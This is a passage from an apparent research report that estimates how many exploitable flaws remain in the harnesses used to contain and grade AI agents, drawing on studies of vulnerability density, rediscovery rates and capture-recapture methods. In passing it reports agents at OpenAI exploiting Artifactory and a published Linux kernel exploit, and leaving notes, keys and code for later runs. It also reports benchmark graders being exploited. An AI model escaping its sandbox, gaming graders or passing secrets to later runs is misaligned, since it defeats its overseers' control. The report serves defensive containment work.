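All these figures come from code that people wrote, mostly before 2016, but AI models now write a growing share of new software. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined public GitHub files attributed to AI tools and found no weakness in 87.9% of them. The best tool for Python produced one detected weakness per 1,739 lines, or 0.58 per KLOC. The best figures for JavaScript and TypeScript were about 1.1 per KLOC.

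Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared code that developers' comments credited to AI with older human code from the same projects. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. High-risk alerts were more frequent in AI code for C and JavaScript, and in human code for Python and Java.

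Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You*, got a less favourable result for Python. They took 285,249 human-written Python functions, asked models to write new versions from the descriptions, and scanned both sets. The scanner found security problems in 22,864 of the functions by OpenAI's model and 15,835 of the human ones. The AI functions were about half as long, so their rate per line was closer to three times the human rate than to the 1.4 times that the raw counts suggest. In C, the human code had more high-severity memory errors.

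The two studies may disagree about Python because Mao and colleagues collected AI code that developers had chosen and edited, whereas Improta and colleagues scanned unedited model output. For a harness, this suggests using the flaw density of human-written code for AI code that somebody has reviewed, and a higher figure for AI code that nobody has. The models in the main comparison are now old. Improta and colleagues also tested a later one, Claude Opus 4.8, and found security problems in about a third of its answers, but they had picked the 600 tasks for that test because those tasks tend to lead to problems.

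### Alerts and vulnerabilities

Ten alerts per KLOC is more than a hundred times Tomcat's vulnerability density, mostly because one figure counts CodeQL alerts and the other counts vulnerabilities. CodeQL is a static-analysis tool, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the two most common kinds of alert concerned unused or ineffective code, and together they made up 45% of alerts on AI code and 51% on human code.

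Alert densities vary widely even with a single tool. Cusick (2025), in *Static Security Vulnerability Scanning of Proprietary and Open-Source Software*, ran a free scanner on Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and got 0.36 alerts per KLOC. Only 108 of the 1,460 alerts were rated high or critical, and many merely flagged a programmer's comment. The same scanner averaged 1.7 alerts per KLOC on a company's business software, none of them high or critical. A 682-line library had six alerts, or 8.8 per KLOC. In a program that short, each alert adds about 1.5 to the density, which is a reason to distrust any density measured on a small grader.

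Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested whether alerts track vulnerabilities. They collected 20,000 versions of C and C++ code, half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix applied, and scanned them with seven configurations of three common tools. One of the tools, Semgrep, flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable versions and 47.9% of the fixed ones. Across the seven configurations, a randomly chosen vulnerable version had more alerts than a randomly chosen fixed one 49.5% to 52.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

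In one case from the experiment, involving the network program HAProxy, CodeQL warned of a possible overflow both before and after the fix, because the fix made the program reject an empty header but left the suspicious line unchanged. Some alerts on fixed code may point to other real flaws, so not every alert is necessarily false. Even so, the experiment shows that an analyst can't use alert density as d in the formula. It also weakens GitHub's evidence that vulnerabilities grow in proportion to code, because GitHub counted CodeQL alerts.

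### Adjusting for a little-studied harness

Even without alerts, the densities in the table run from 0.003 to 1.2, partly because people can count only the vulnerabilities they know about, as Malaiya cautions in *Vulnerability Discovery Models*. BoringSSL, an extreme case, had one CVE of its own from 2010 to 2020, but Blessing and colleagues showed from the code and project records that at least 35 of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities had affected it. For the roughly 89,000 lines that Google had kept, the density is 0.01 per KLOC if only the one CVE is counted and 0.39 if those 35 vulnerabilities are counted.

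An in-house harness will usually have a vulnerability record as empty as BoringSSL's. Its estimate should therefore come from software that many people have searched for flaws, and should be higher than that software's recorded density. The OpenSSL release with the most CVEs per thousand lines of code, 1.76, was the one that introduced Heartbleed. Blessing and colleagues think the attention that followed Heartbleed may partly explain the high density.

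The estimate depends on the age of the code. Malaiya notes that new code has a higher defect density than reused code because it has had less testing, and that further defects can arise where the two meet. Much of a harness is new code connecting old components, which raises the estimate. For the old components themselves, the estimate should be lower than published densities suggest, because those densities count every vulnerability people have found over the years, and developers have since fixed most of them. An analyst who applied Ubuntu's 0.403 to every line of an up-to-date copy of Linux would count many flaws that are gone.

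Exposure to outside input raises the estimate. Malaiya expects higher densities in programs where more of the code handles such input, such as web servers and browsers. Wagner's model for Tomcat, which used densities from Windows and Red Hat Linux, predicted 0.006 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, less than a tenth of the observed density. Wagner suggests that Tomcat's density was higher because almost every part of it can be accessed from outside. Much of a harness is similarly exposed because it handles an agent's replies, files and commands.

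OpenSSL's figure is probably too high for most harness code, though. Its code is unusually complex, with more than twice as many independent paths as Wireshark's on the measure Blessing and colleagues used. Memory errors also made up 37% of the vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries they studied, and Python, a common harness language, prevents most of those.

A range of 0.1 to 1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines seems reasonable for new harness code that handles an agent's input. That is one to ten vulnerabilities for every 10,000 lines the agent can reach. The Windows figures are too low to be a useful guide. The estimate for old components should be lower, and depends on how many of their vulnerabilities remain undiscovered or unpatched.

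### From vulnerability to exploitable flaw

The number of exploitable flaws is V multiplied by e, the share of vulnerabilities that a specified agent could find and use within its budget.

The closest published figure comes from *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks. VulnCheck combined two lists of vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI, 1,061 in all, and found 14 of them (1.3%) in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The equivalent ratio for all vulnerabilities was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023, largely because the number of published vulnerabilities grew faster than the number exploited.

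The 1.3% figure measures how many flaws attackers chose to exploit, so it would be a mistake to use it for e. VulnCheck's numbers imply about 35,000 new CVEs in six months, and a criminal needs only a few that work against many victims. Content management systems, which run a large share of the world's websites, accounted for a third of the 495 vulnerabilities newly added to the catalogue. A flaw in an obscure package proxy may be easy to exploit and still not be worth a criminal's time. An agent in a harness can't choose a more popular target, so it works on whatever software the harness contains.

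The catalogue also includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The median delay between publication and evidence of an attack was 80 days. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the largest AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May, so attackers had little time to use what those programmes found. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. VulnCheck knows of one exploited vulnerability from Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, which is 0.8% of the 126 resulting CVEs but 0.004% of the 23,000 findings Anthropic reported.

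VulnCheck recorded attacks on 28 vulnerabilities in AI products, including gateways that pass requests to models and platforms that spread work across machines. Some harnesses use similar software. If more companies install such software, criminals will have more reason to attack it, and its exploitation rate could rise without any new flaw in the code.

OpenAI's July incident suggests that 1.3% is far too low for a capable agent. The agents exploited what appear to be four vulnerabilities in Artifactory alone. If only 1.3% of Artifactory's vulnerabilities were usable, it would have had to contain about 300 for the agents to find four they could use. But the incident is a selected case, so it can't supply a value for e either. That value has to come from testing agents with the capability and budget that the estimate is meant to cover.

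### Flaws that do not scale with code

Vulnerability densities largely leave out misconfigurations and design errors. GitHub's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in internal controls and security procedures, but its analysis includes only those that attackers can exploit through software. How people use a component can matter more than the component's own code. Blessing and colleagues cite a study by Lazar and colleagues in which only 17% of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities were in the cryptographic libraries. Most came from applications that used the libraries incorrectly, and making a library shorter would not necessarily prevent such mistakes.

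Seven of the eight containment incidents in the previous section required no vulnerability in the harness's code, so an estimate based on flaws per thousand lines would have missed their causes. The misconfigured network at Irregular, for example, would have been just as open in a harness a tenth of the size.

The method works even less well for scoring flaws, since many break no security rule and would not appear in a CVE count. At OpenSSL's density, a 500-line grader would contain about 0.6 vulnerabilities, yet BenchJack produced a working exploit for every benchmark it audited.

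The number of such flaws is more likely to depend on how many components a harness has, what each is allowed to do and which of them can communicate. Five components can form 10 pairs and ten can form 45, so the number of connections to check can grow much faster than the code. An engineer can compare those connections, the permissions and the network rules with what the evaluation is supposed to allow. Any flaws found this way should be added to the estimate from lines of code, because that estimate leaves them out whatever flaw density is used.

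## How long flaws stay hidden and how often they are found twice

The densities in the previous section count only flaws that people had already found. How many remain in the code depends on how quickly programmers add them and how long each one lasts before somebody finds and fixes it. An operator also needs to know whether separate searchers tend to find the same flaws, because fixing some flaws doesn't help if the agent would have used a different one anyway. Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from ordinary software. The best-known figures seem to contradict each other, mostly because they count different things.

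### Fourteen years of secret exploits

Unpublished flaws are hard to study. Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined some in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, using the records of a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Each exploit used at least one zero-day, a vulnerability for which the vendor has released no fix.

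This study measures the time from when BUSBY, a skilled group, finds a vulnerability to when someone else makes it public. It leaves out the time the flaw had already spent in the code. The lifetime estimates use only the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were clearly either still secret or public.

About half of the 127 exploits were still secret when the records ended in March 2016, so averaging only the exposed ones would have underestimated lifetimes. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A quarter of the exploits were exposed within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. To estimate the mean, they had to extend the survival curve past the end of the data. They assumed that the risk of exposure stays constant, which gave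 a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

This can be checked against their published life table, in which 63 exploits became public during roughly 434 exploit-years of observation, a risk of 0.145 a year. If the risk were constant, the mean life would be 1/0.145, or 6.9 years. However, 26 of the 63 became public within a year of BUSBY's discovery, more than a constant risk would produce. One possible explanation is that the stock included some flaws that many people could find and others that very few could, so the easy ones became public early.

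The 6.9-year figure applies to exploits. An exploit may need several vulnerabilities and stops being secret when any one of them becomes public, so single vulnerabilities probably last longer. However, the analysis leaves out 21 exploits that stopped working on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lost most of their exploits this way. A harness under active development may also lose flaws through such rewrites, but an abandoned benchmark will not. Ablon and Bogart class BUSBY's 13 exploits for abandoned products as immortal.

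They found no characteristic that reliably marked a flaw as long-lived. Exploits for open-source and closed-source software had almost the same life expectancy, 6.5 and 6.9 years. With only 63 exposures to analyse, though, they could easily have missed real differences.

The median of 22 days to a working exploit, mentioned earlier, is counted from BUSBY's discovery of the vulnerability. Developers took a month or less in 71% of cases and 955 days in the slowest, though these are calendar days and include periods when nobody was working on the problem. Ablon and Bogart added about a month for finding the vulnerability and estimated the labour cost at roughly $30,000 per exploit. That is three times what Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest spending on an agent before treating an environment as effectively secure. Their test would be weak if agents cost as much as people, but agents cost far less.

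### Two figures that do not fit together

Ablon and Bogart's study is best known for reporting that, for a given stockpile of zero-days, others have discovered and disclosed about 5.7% after a year. In *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) still cite this figure as an estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered.

If every exploit faced a constant 5.7% chance of exposure each year, the share surviving after *t* years would be 0.943 to the power *t*. The mean life would be −1/ln(0.943), or about 17 years, two and a half times the 6.9 years in the same study. A mean life of 6.9 years would require a yearly chance of exposure of about 13.5%.

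Much of the discrepancy comes from the denominator. The 5.7% is calculated over a wider stock of 192 exploits, including those for abandoned products, those that no longer worked on current versions and those whose status BUSBY did not know. Most of these could not become public in the sense the study required, or nobody could tell whether they had. In a typical year, only about 48% of the stock was both secret and still usable against current software. If the denominator includes only those exploits and the ones exposed that year, the rate rises from 5.8% to about 11%. This correction is rough because it combines medians that may come from different years.

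The rest probably comes from the choice of average. Ablon and Bogart calculated the percentage exposed in each year and took the median. The yearly percentages varied widely (standard deviation 6.8 points), and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. The effect is stronger over shorter periods. For 90-day windows the median was 0.87%, whereas a constant risk of 0.145 a year would give 3.5%. For 30-day windows it was zero, although exploits were becoming public throughout.

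If someone has just found a flaw, the life table is a better guide than either headline to the chance that another party will find it within a year. It puts the share exposed in the first year at 21%. That is probably a little high, because the table leaves out exploits that could not be exposed, but the 26 early exposures are still 13% of all 207 exploits.

### Duplicate reports to software vendors

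In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery using vendors' bug records for Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They divided the number of vulnerabilities reported by at least two different parties by the total number in the sample, counting each vulnerability once even if it had five reporters. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included those of medium severity.

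| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate report | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. In the July version, Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's records, but some of those labels marked flaws that one person had reported twice. Others marked repeat reports from Google's own fuzzing system, which feeds a program junk input until it crashes. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. Herr and colleagues kept the cases in which the fuzzer and an outsider had both found a flaw, which seems right because attackers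 use fuzzers too.

A vendor sees duplicate reports of a flaw only for a short time, because people have little reason to report it once the vendor has published it. The count then stops even if others would have kept finding the flaw. Duplicates had arrived for 6.9% of Chrome's vulnerabilities within a month of the first report and 9.5% within three months. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. Duplicates may level off partly because flaws get fixed, rather than because few other people would find them.

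Poor records also hide duplicates. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The 3.5% rate is therefore based on two recorded cases and omits the most famous one. Other errors inflate the count of duplicates, since people hoping for a reward may report the same flaw under several names.

### What separates the two studies

Herr and colleagues rejected the RAND rate as too low and singled out the claim that less than 1% of flaws are found again within 90 days. The studies' rates are much closer when measured the same way, as the share of flaws found again within a year. That share is 13% to 21% in the RAND data, 10.2% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

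The remaining difference is whose discoveries the studies compare. The vendor records contain only flaws that somebody chose to report, often in popular products with reward programs, where many people use similar tools. Professionals thought BUSBY's flaws were worth turning into exploits. The RAND data count a second discovery only if the finder made the flaw public, so they omit any rediscovery that another secretive group kept quiet.

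The rediscovery rate probably also depends on how easy a flaw is to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe vulnerabilities had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next tier. If severe flaws are harder to find, a set of flaws chosen for serious use should have a lower rediscovery rate than a vendor's whole list.

The operator of a harness needs to know the chance that a particular agent would find a flaw that a particular auditor has found. Neither study measured this. The RAND data compare one group's discoveries with those of the whole public, and the vendor data count a match between any two reporters.

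### Repeat reports in 2026

Language models have since made it much easier to search for flaws, and maintainers of open-source software began to describe far more duplicate reports. In May 2026, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were being reported more than once. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had already told the list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, when the finder and vendor keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

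The Linux project also received duplicate reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complaining about "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* adds that the project had just adopted formal rules for reports made with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gave the same explanation as Torvalds for duplicates at curl, a widely used data transfer program.

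None of this is a measurement like Herr and colleagues'. Bagnall's figure of a third is one developer's impression of one project, and Torvalds was complaining about the workload, which would grow with the number of reports even if the rate of duplication did not rise. ROI AI (2026), a company writing to the same thread from its sales address, objected that it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate.

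The company has a stake in the answer, but the objection has some merit. If a third of valid bugs drew repeat reports, the chance that none of twelve unrelated bugs would draw one is about 0.8%. At the older rate of 12.7%, the chance is 20%. Either that project had less duplication than Samba, or its maintainers had not finished sorting the reports, which would be consistent with the word "yet".

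Controlled comparisons also show little overlap. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran three models on the same code with the same method. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. One of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's results. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) covers a vendor's report in which AI security tools agreed on 5% of findings.

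Some of this disagreement may come from false alarms. Bagnall observed that invalid reports to Samba each seemed to be invalid in a different way, so lists that still contain invalid findings will overlap less than lists of real flaws. But a popular project can still receive many duplicate reports even if any two searchers find few of the same flaws, because it has so many searchers.

Suppose each searcher has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. With two searchers, only 0.5% of the flaws that anyone finds will be found at least twice. With a hundred searchers, that share rises to 42%, even though each searcher's chance of finding a given flaw is the same. A third of Samba's bugs could therefore be reported more than once just because many more people now use a model to search Samba. If they also use the same model, their searches are not independent and there will be even more duplication.

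The low cost of searching helps explain why different people find the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models 18 attempts each at six known bugs associated with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the intended bug in five of its attempts, at a total cost of $61, or about $12 per success. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. These costs are not directly comparable with RAND's $30,000, because an identified bug is not yet a working exploit, but the gap is large enough to remain after a substantial adjustment for that difference.

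Valsorda (2026) concludes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that keeping flaws secret now matters much less, because attackers can use their own models to look for them. That is plausible for software as heavily searched as Linux. But the comparison of models suggests it is less reliable as a general rule, because whether a second searcher finds a given bug still depends heavily on which model they use.

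### Whether the supply runs out

The value of searching for vulnerabilities depends on whether they are sparse or dense, a question the security researcher Dan Geer posed in 2014. Each fix noticeably reduces the number left if they are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. Ablon and Bogart recount that Geer thought vulnerabilities were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them up, while Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful.

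A low rediscovery rate may mean that there are a great many flaws, or that each flaw is so hard to find that chance decides who finds it. Ablon and Bogart point out that both could be true at once. Their records include 24 exploits for which somebody had published another vulnerability in the same area of code. Nine of the 24 had survived, even though every other searcher could see from the published flaw where to look.

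Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding and fixing vulnerabilities did little good in the long run. Rescorla's study of mature software found that the rate of discovery did not clearly fall as people fixed more flaws. The argument also depends on rediscovery being rare, because fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found protects nobody. Andy Ozment responded to this point the same year. Ozment counted the Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder and, according to Herr and colleagues, found a rediscovery rate of just under 8%.

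Ozment and Stuart Schechter then tested for depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit its code repeatedly. In 2006 they reported that discoveries of flaws in its original code had declined slowly over seven and a half years. For flaws known to have been in the first version they studied, the median time from release to discovery was at least 2.6 years. This is a lower bound because old flaws found after the study ended could only raise the median.

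The two results are at least partly compatible. Ozment and Schechter separated the original code from later additions, so new flaws could not hide the disappearance of old ones. A count for a whole product includes both, so it may stay level for years while the original code improves. But a fall in discoveries can also mean that people have stopped looking, or that they have found all that their methods can find. Lbath and colleagues regard the question as open, and the rise in severe, decade-old bugs reported in 2026 suggests that much old code seemed clean only because earlier searches had missed its flaws.

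New software can also look clean because attackers don't know it well yet. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei, Blaze and Smith examined the time between a product's release and its first published vulnerability, which they called the honeymoon. They found that its length depended more on how familiar attackers were with the system than on the quality of the code. Reused code shortened it, because attackers already knew that code. Herr and colleagues similarly suggest that the rediscovery rate in Chrome's records was negligible for 2009, its first full year, because few people were looking at it yet.

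A new in-house harness starts in a honeymoon period, the time before anyone finds its first flaw. Few people outside the laboratory have seen it, so a first year with no known flaws is weak evidence that the code is sound. The honeymoon may be short, however, because an agent can read in minutes what a human attacker would need weeks to learn, and parts such as the kernel and the package proxy are already familiar.

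Flaws in harnesses so far look dense rather than sparse, because new exploits soon followed the fixes both in OpenAI's Artifactory and in several of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues patched. In the benchmarks, though, one design choice was producing the exploits, so changing it might remove most of the flaws at once.

### From lifetimes to the number of flaws present

To estimate how many flaws a program contains at a given moment, an analyst needs to know how long flaws last after a programmer introduces them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2022) is the largest such study of open-source software. It is hard to determine when a programmer introduced any one flaw, but the study showed that an automatic method could get the average lifetime of a large group about right. Flaws lasted around four years on average from introduction to fix, ranging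 from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL.

*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) traced 549 patched Android vulnerabilities back to the lines of code involved and gave a minimum and a maximum estimate of how long each had stayed hidden. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) also estimated about four years, but it counted from the earliest version that might be affected. GitHub acknowledges that this probably makes the figure too high. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of zero-day attacks that began its count much later.

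| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues, open source | Flaw enters the code | Fix | Mean about 4 years |
| *Hey Google*, Android | Flaw enters the code | Patch | Mean 2.4 to 3.7 years |
| GitHub, open source | Earliest version possibly affected | Detection | About 4 years |
| Ozment and Schechter, OpenBSD | Release of first version studied | Report | Median at least 2.6 years |
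| Ablon and Bogart, BUSBY exploits | Private discovery | Public disclosure | Mean 6.9 years |
| Zero-day attacks, cited by Lbath and colleagues | First attack | Public disclosure | Mean 312 days |

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes its measure as the time maintainers took to resolve a reported vulnerability, which would be different from how long a flaw stays hidden. Its averages of 2.3 to 4.0 years for different collections of open-source packages are therefore best left out of the comparison, even though they seem to agree with the other estimates.

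The number of flaws follows from the lifetime by a short argument. Suppose programmers introduce λ flaws a year and each lasts T years on average. Over a long period of Y years they introduce λY flaws, which spend a total of λYT flaw-years in the code. Dividing by the Y years gives the average number present at any moment:

N = λ × T

If a team adds 6,000 lines of agent-facing code a year, with 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines (the middle of the range suggested in the previous section), it introduces three vulnerabilities a year. If each lasts four years, the harness will contain about 12 at any time. Halving either the number introduced each year or their lifetime would reduce that to about six.

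The formula holds only when flaws leave the code as fast as they enter it, and a young harness has not reached that point. If the risk of discovery is constant, the number after *t* years is N × (1 − e^(−t/T)), so the harness in the example would have about three vulnerabilities after one year and eight after four. Third-party components, however, arrive with flaws that have built up over many years. GitHub thought that, if developers were adding flaws to open-source software at a constant rate, discovery was well behind introduction. In that case the number of flaws would still be growing, and the formula would give its eventual level.

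The value of T is also uncertain, and probably too low for a harness. Lifetimes measured from introduction to fix include only flaws that somebody eventually fixed, so they leave out a flaw that everyone has missed for fifteen years. The projects in these studies also have many outside users and researchers looking for faults, while an in-house harness may have only a few engineers with other work to do. However, a team that often rewrites its harness will remove some flaws by accident, as vendors did with 21 of BUSBY's flaws. The RAND study's figure of 6.9 years can't be used for T because it is measured from when a skilled group finds the flaw.

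### What an operator gains from a fix

Fixing a known flaw protects a harness only if the agent would otherwise have found and used that flaw. Suppose 12 flaws remain, any one of them is enough to get out, and the agent has an independent 20% chance of finding each within its budget. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. If the operator fixes three of them at random, the chance falls only to 87%. The operator would have to fix nine of the 12 to bring it below 50%.

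If the harness had only three flaws, fixing two would cut the agent's chance from 49% to 20%. Geer's question of whether flaws are sparse or dense matters here because the same amount of work lowers that chance far more when they are sparse. Fixing a few flaws does little in a dense harness, which is a reason to favor changes that remove many at once, such as moving the grader out of the agent's container.

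Operators do not have to fix flaws at random, however. If the agent could find only three of the 12 flaws, and an auditor found exactly those, fixing them would stop it completely. So the auditor's overlap with the agent can matter more than the number of flaws the auditor finds. An audit by the same model that will later take the evaluation, with the same tools and a larger budget, is more likely than a human review or a different scanner to find the flaws that model would find. Low overlap is useful when the aim is to collect as many flaws as possible, but it is a problem for an operator relying on one auditor to anticipate one agent.

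A single scan is not enough, even with the right model. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how many published vulnerabilities, first found by an AI system, other models could find again when given the relevant files. Repeated scanning gave the most consistent improvement, and spreading the same number of scans over different models helped further because the vulnerabilities they missed only partly overlapped. Scanning with different models would suit a harness that has to hold several models, or one that its operators will use for models they have not yet seen.

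The number of runs matters for the same reason as the number of people searching Samba. An auditor who finds a flaw once in a hundred attempts might reasonably call it obscure. But if each evaluation run had the same 1% chance of finding it, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 500 runs would. The chance per run will usually be lower, because most agents in ordinary runs are not looking for a way out, but Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006 runs. At that scale, a rediscovery rate measured between two searchers would badly understate the danger.

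Published flaws are worth fixing whatever the rediscovery rate, because the agent does not have to discover them. Bagnall warns that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and on 19 July the agents at OpenAI adapted a published exploit for the Linux kernel. Agents can also learn of unpublished flaws from earlier runs, as happened when OpenAI's agents left notes, keys and code for later ones.

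## Estimating undiscovered flaws from overlapping searches

The overlap between two searches can help estimate how many flaws both missed. If two auditors search the same harness separately and report mostly the same flaws, they have probably found most of what such auditors can find. If their lists hardly overlap, many more flaws probably remain. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, uses the overlap to estimate the total.

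### The two-search estimate

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested using capture-recapture to settle whether software flaws are sparse or dense, and illustrated the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and releases them. A week later, the biologist catches 62 frogs, six of them marked. About a tenth of the second catch is marked, so the 41 marked frogs are probably about a tenth of the frogs in the pond.

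For a harness, suppose the total number of flaws is N. The first search finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. If the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the first search should have found the same share of the second list as it found of all the flaws:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for the total gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

which is 424 for the frogs. The two searches have found n₁ + n₂ − m different flaws between them. Subtracting that from N leaves (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m flaws that both missed.

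This formula tends to give too high a total when m is small, and no total at all when m is zero. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman published a correction:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's correction lowers the frog estimate to 377. The correction matters for harness audits because they may find only a handful of flaws. If two audits find five and four flaws with one in common, the basic formula gives 20 and Chapman's gives 14. A second shared flaw would lower Chapman's figure to nine, so an estimate from so few flaws is very rough.

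An operator who fixes the flaws from one audit before starting the next can't count the overlap, because the second audit can't find the fixed flaws again. Geer describes a removal method for this case. If the two audits find n₁ and n₂ of an original N flaws, and each finds the same share of the flaws present, then n₁ / N = n₂ / (N − n₁), so N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). Ten flaws in the first audit and six in the second would suggest a total of 25. If the second audit finds as many as the first, the formula gives no finite estimate. Something like this may have happened in the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues patched and audited again.

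### Two runs of the same model

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 models each search the same program twice for flaws. The harness in the title is the software that runs the searching agent. The program, which they call Conduit to hide its identity, is a gateway that passes requests to language models. Conduit's flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised reports of them.

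Any estimate depends on what the study counts as one finding. Models often describe the same flaw in different words or give different locations for it, and a single report may cover several flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde split the reports into separate claims and matched each claim to a master list of root causes, using a "one-fix rule" much like the independent-fix test. A run gets credit for each root cause only once, even if it reports that cause several times. A finding counts only if the model confirms it on a second look and a model from another family reviews it. A new root cause also needs a working demonstration. A flaw that a model finds and then wrongly rejects therefore counts as missed.

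Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model confirmed 127 security root causes in its first run and 115 in its second. It found 82 of them both times, so the runs found 160 different root causes in total. The estimated total is 127 × 115 / 82, or about 178, so the two runs together probably missed about 18. Chapman's correction changes the estimate by less than one. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 166 to 190.

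But the other 23 models found 105 root causes that GLM-5.3 missed in both runs, so the true total is at least 265, far above the top of the interval.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Different findings | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 178 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 64 | 31 | 68 | 72 |
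| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| All 24 models | | | | 265 | |

The same calculation gives between 22 and 178 flaws for each of the 24 models, so every estimate is too low. Gemma, a small model, had the most consistent runs and one of the worst estimates. It missed at least 242 flaws, even though its second run repeated all 19 findings from the first, which would imply that it had missed none.

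### Why similar searches give too low a total

Some flaws are easier to find than others, which lowers the estimate even if the runs are independent. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 90% chance of turning up in a run, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, a run finds 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and two runs share 81 easy flaws and one hard one. The estimate is then 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122, when the true total is 200. Nearly all of the overlap comes from easy flaws, so it is a poor guide to how many hard ones remain.

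For two runs of the same agent, the estimate is close to N / (1 + c²), where c measures how much the chance of discovery varies between flaws (its standard deviation divided by its mean). In the example, c is 0.8. If Conduit had exactly 265 root causes, a c of 0.7 would explain GLM-5.3's estimate, so the shortfall doesn't need an unusual explanation.

Running the same model again does little to correct this, because the flaws that are hard for it to find stay hard. Different models are a better choice, but they may still miss the same flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, every model used the same main prompt and searched the same 150 or so files, chosen by a pattern-matching scan, so the runs were unlikely to find flaws elsewhere in the program. Rechecks of rejected reports and experiments with other prompts later confirmed another 65 security flaws and ordinary bugs that had not been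 credited to any of the 48 runs.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when they began using capture-recapture on inspections in which several people reviewed a design separately. Vander Wiel and Votta simulated such inspections in 1993 and, according to Geer, advised sorting the faults into groups of similar difficulty and making an estimate for each group. With the average counts from the example of 200 flaws, this gives the correct estimate of 100 for each group (90 × 90 / 81 for the easy flaws and 10 × 10 / 1 for the hard ones). But the estimate for the hard group depends on a single shared flaw, and would fall to 50 if the runs happened to share two.

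### Findings seen only once or twice

With three or more searches, an auditor can also base the estimate on how many searches found each flaw. Flaws that only one or two searches found are the most useful, because they most resemble the flaws nobody has found.

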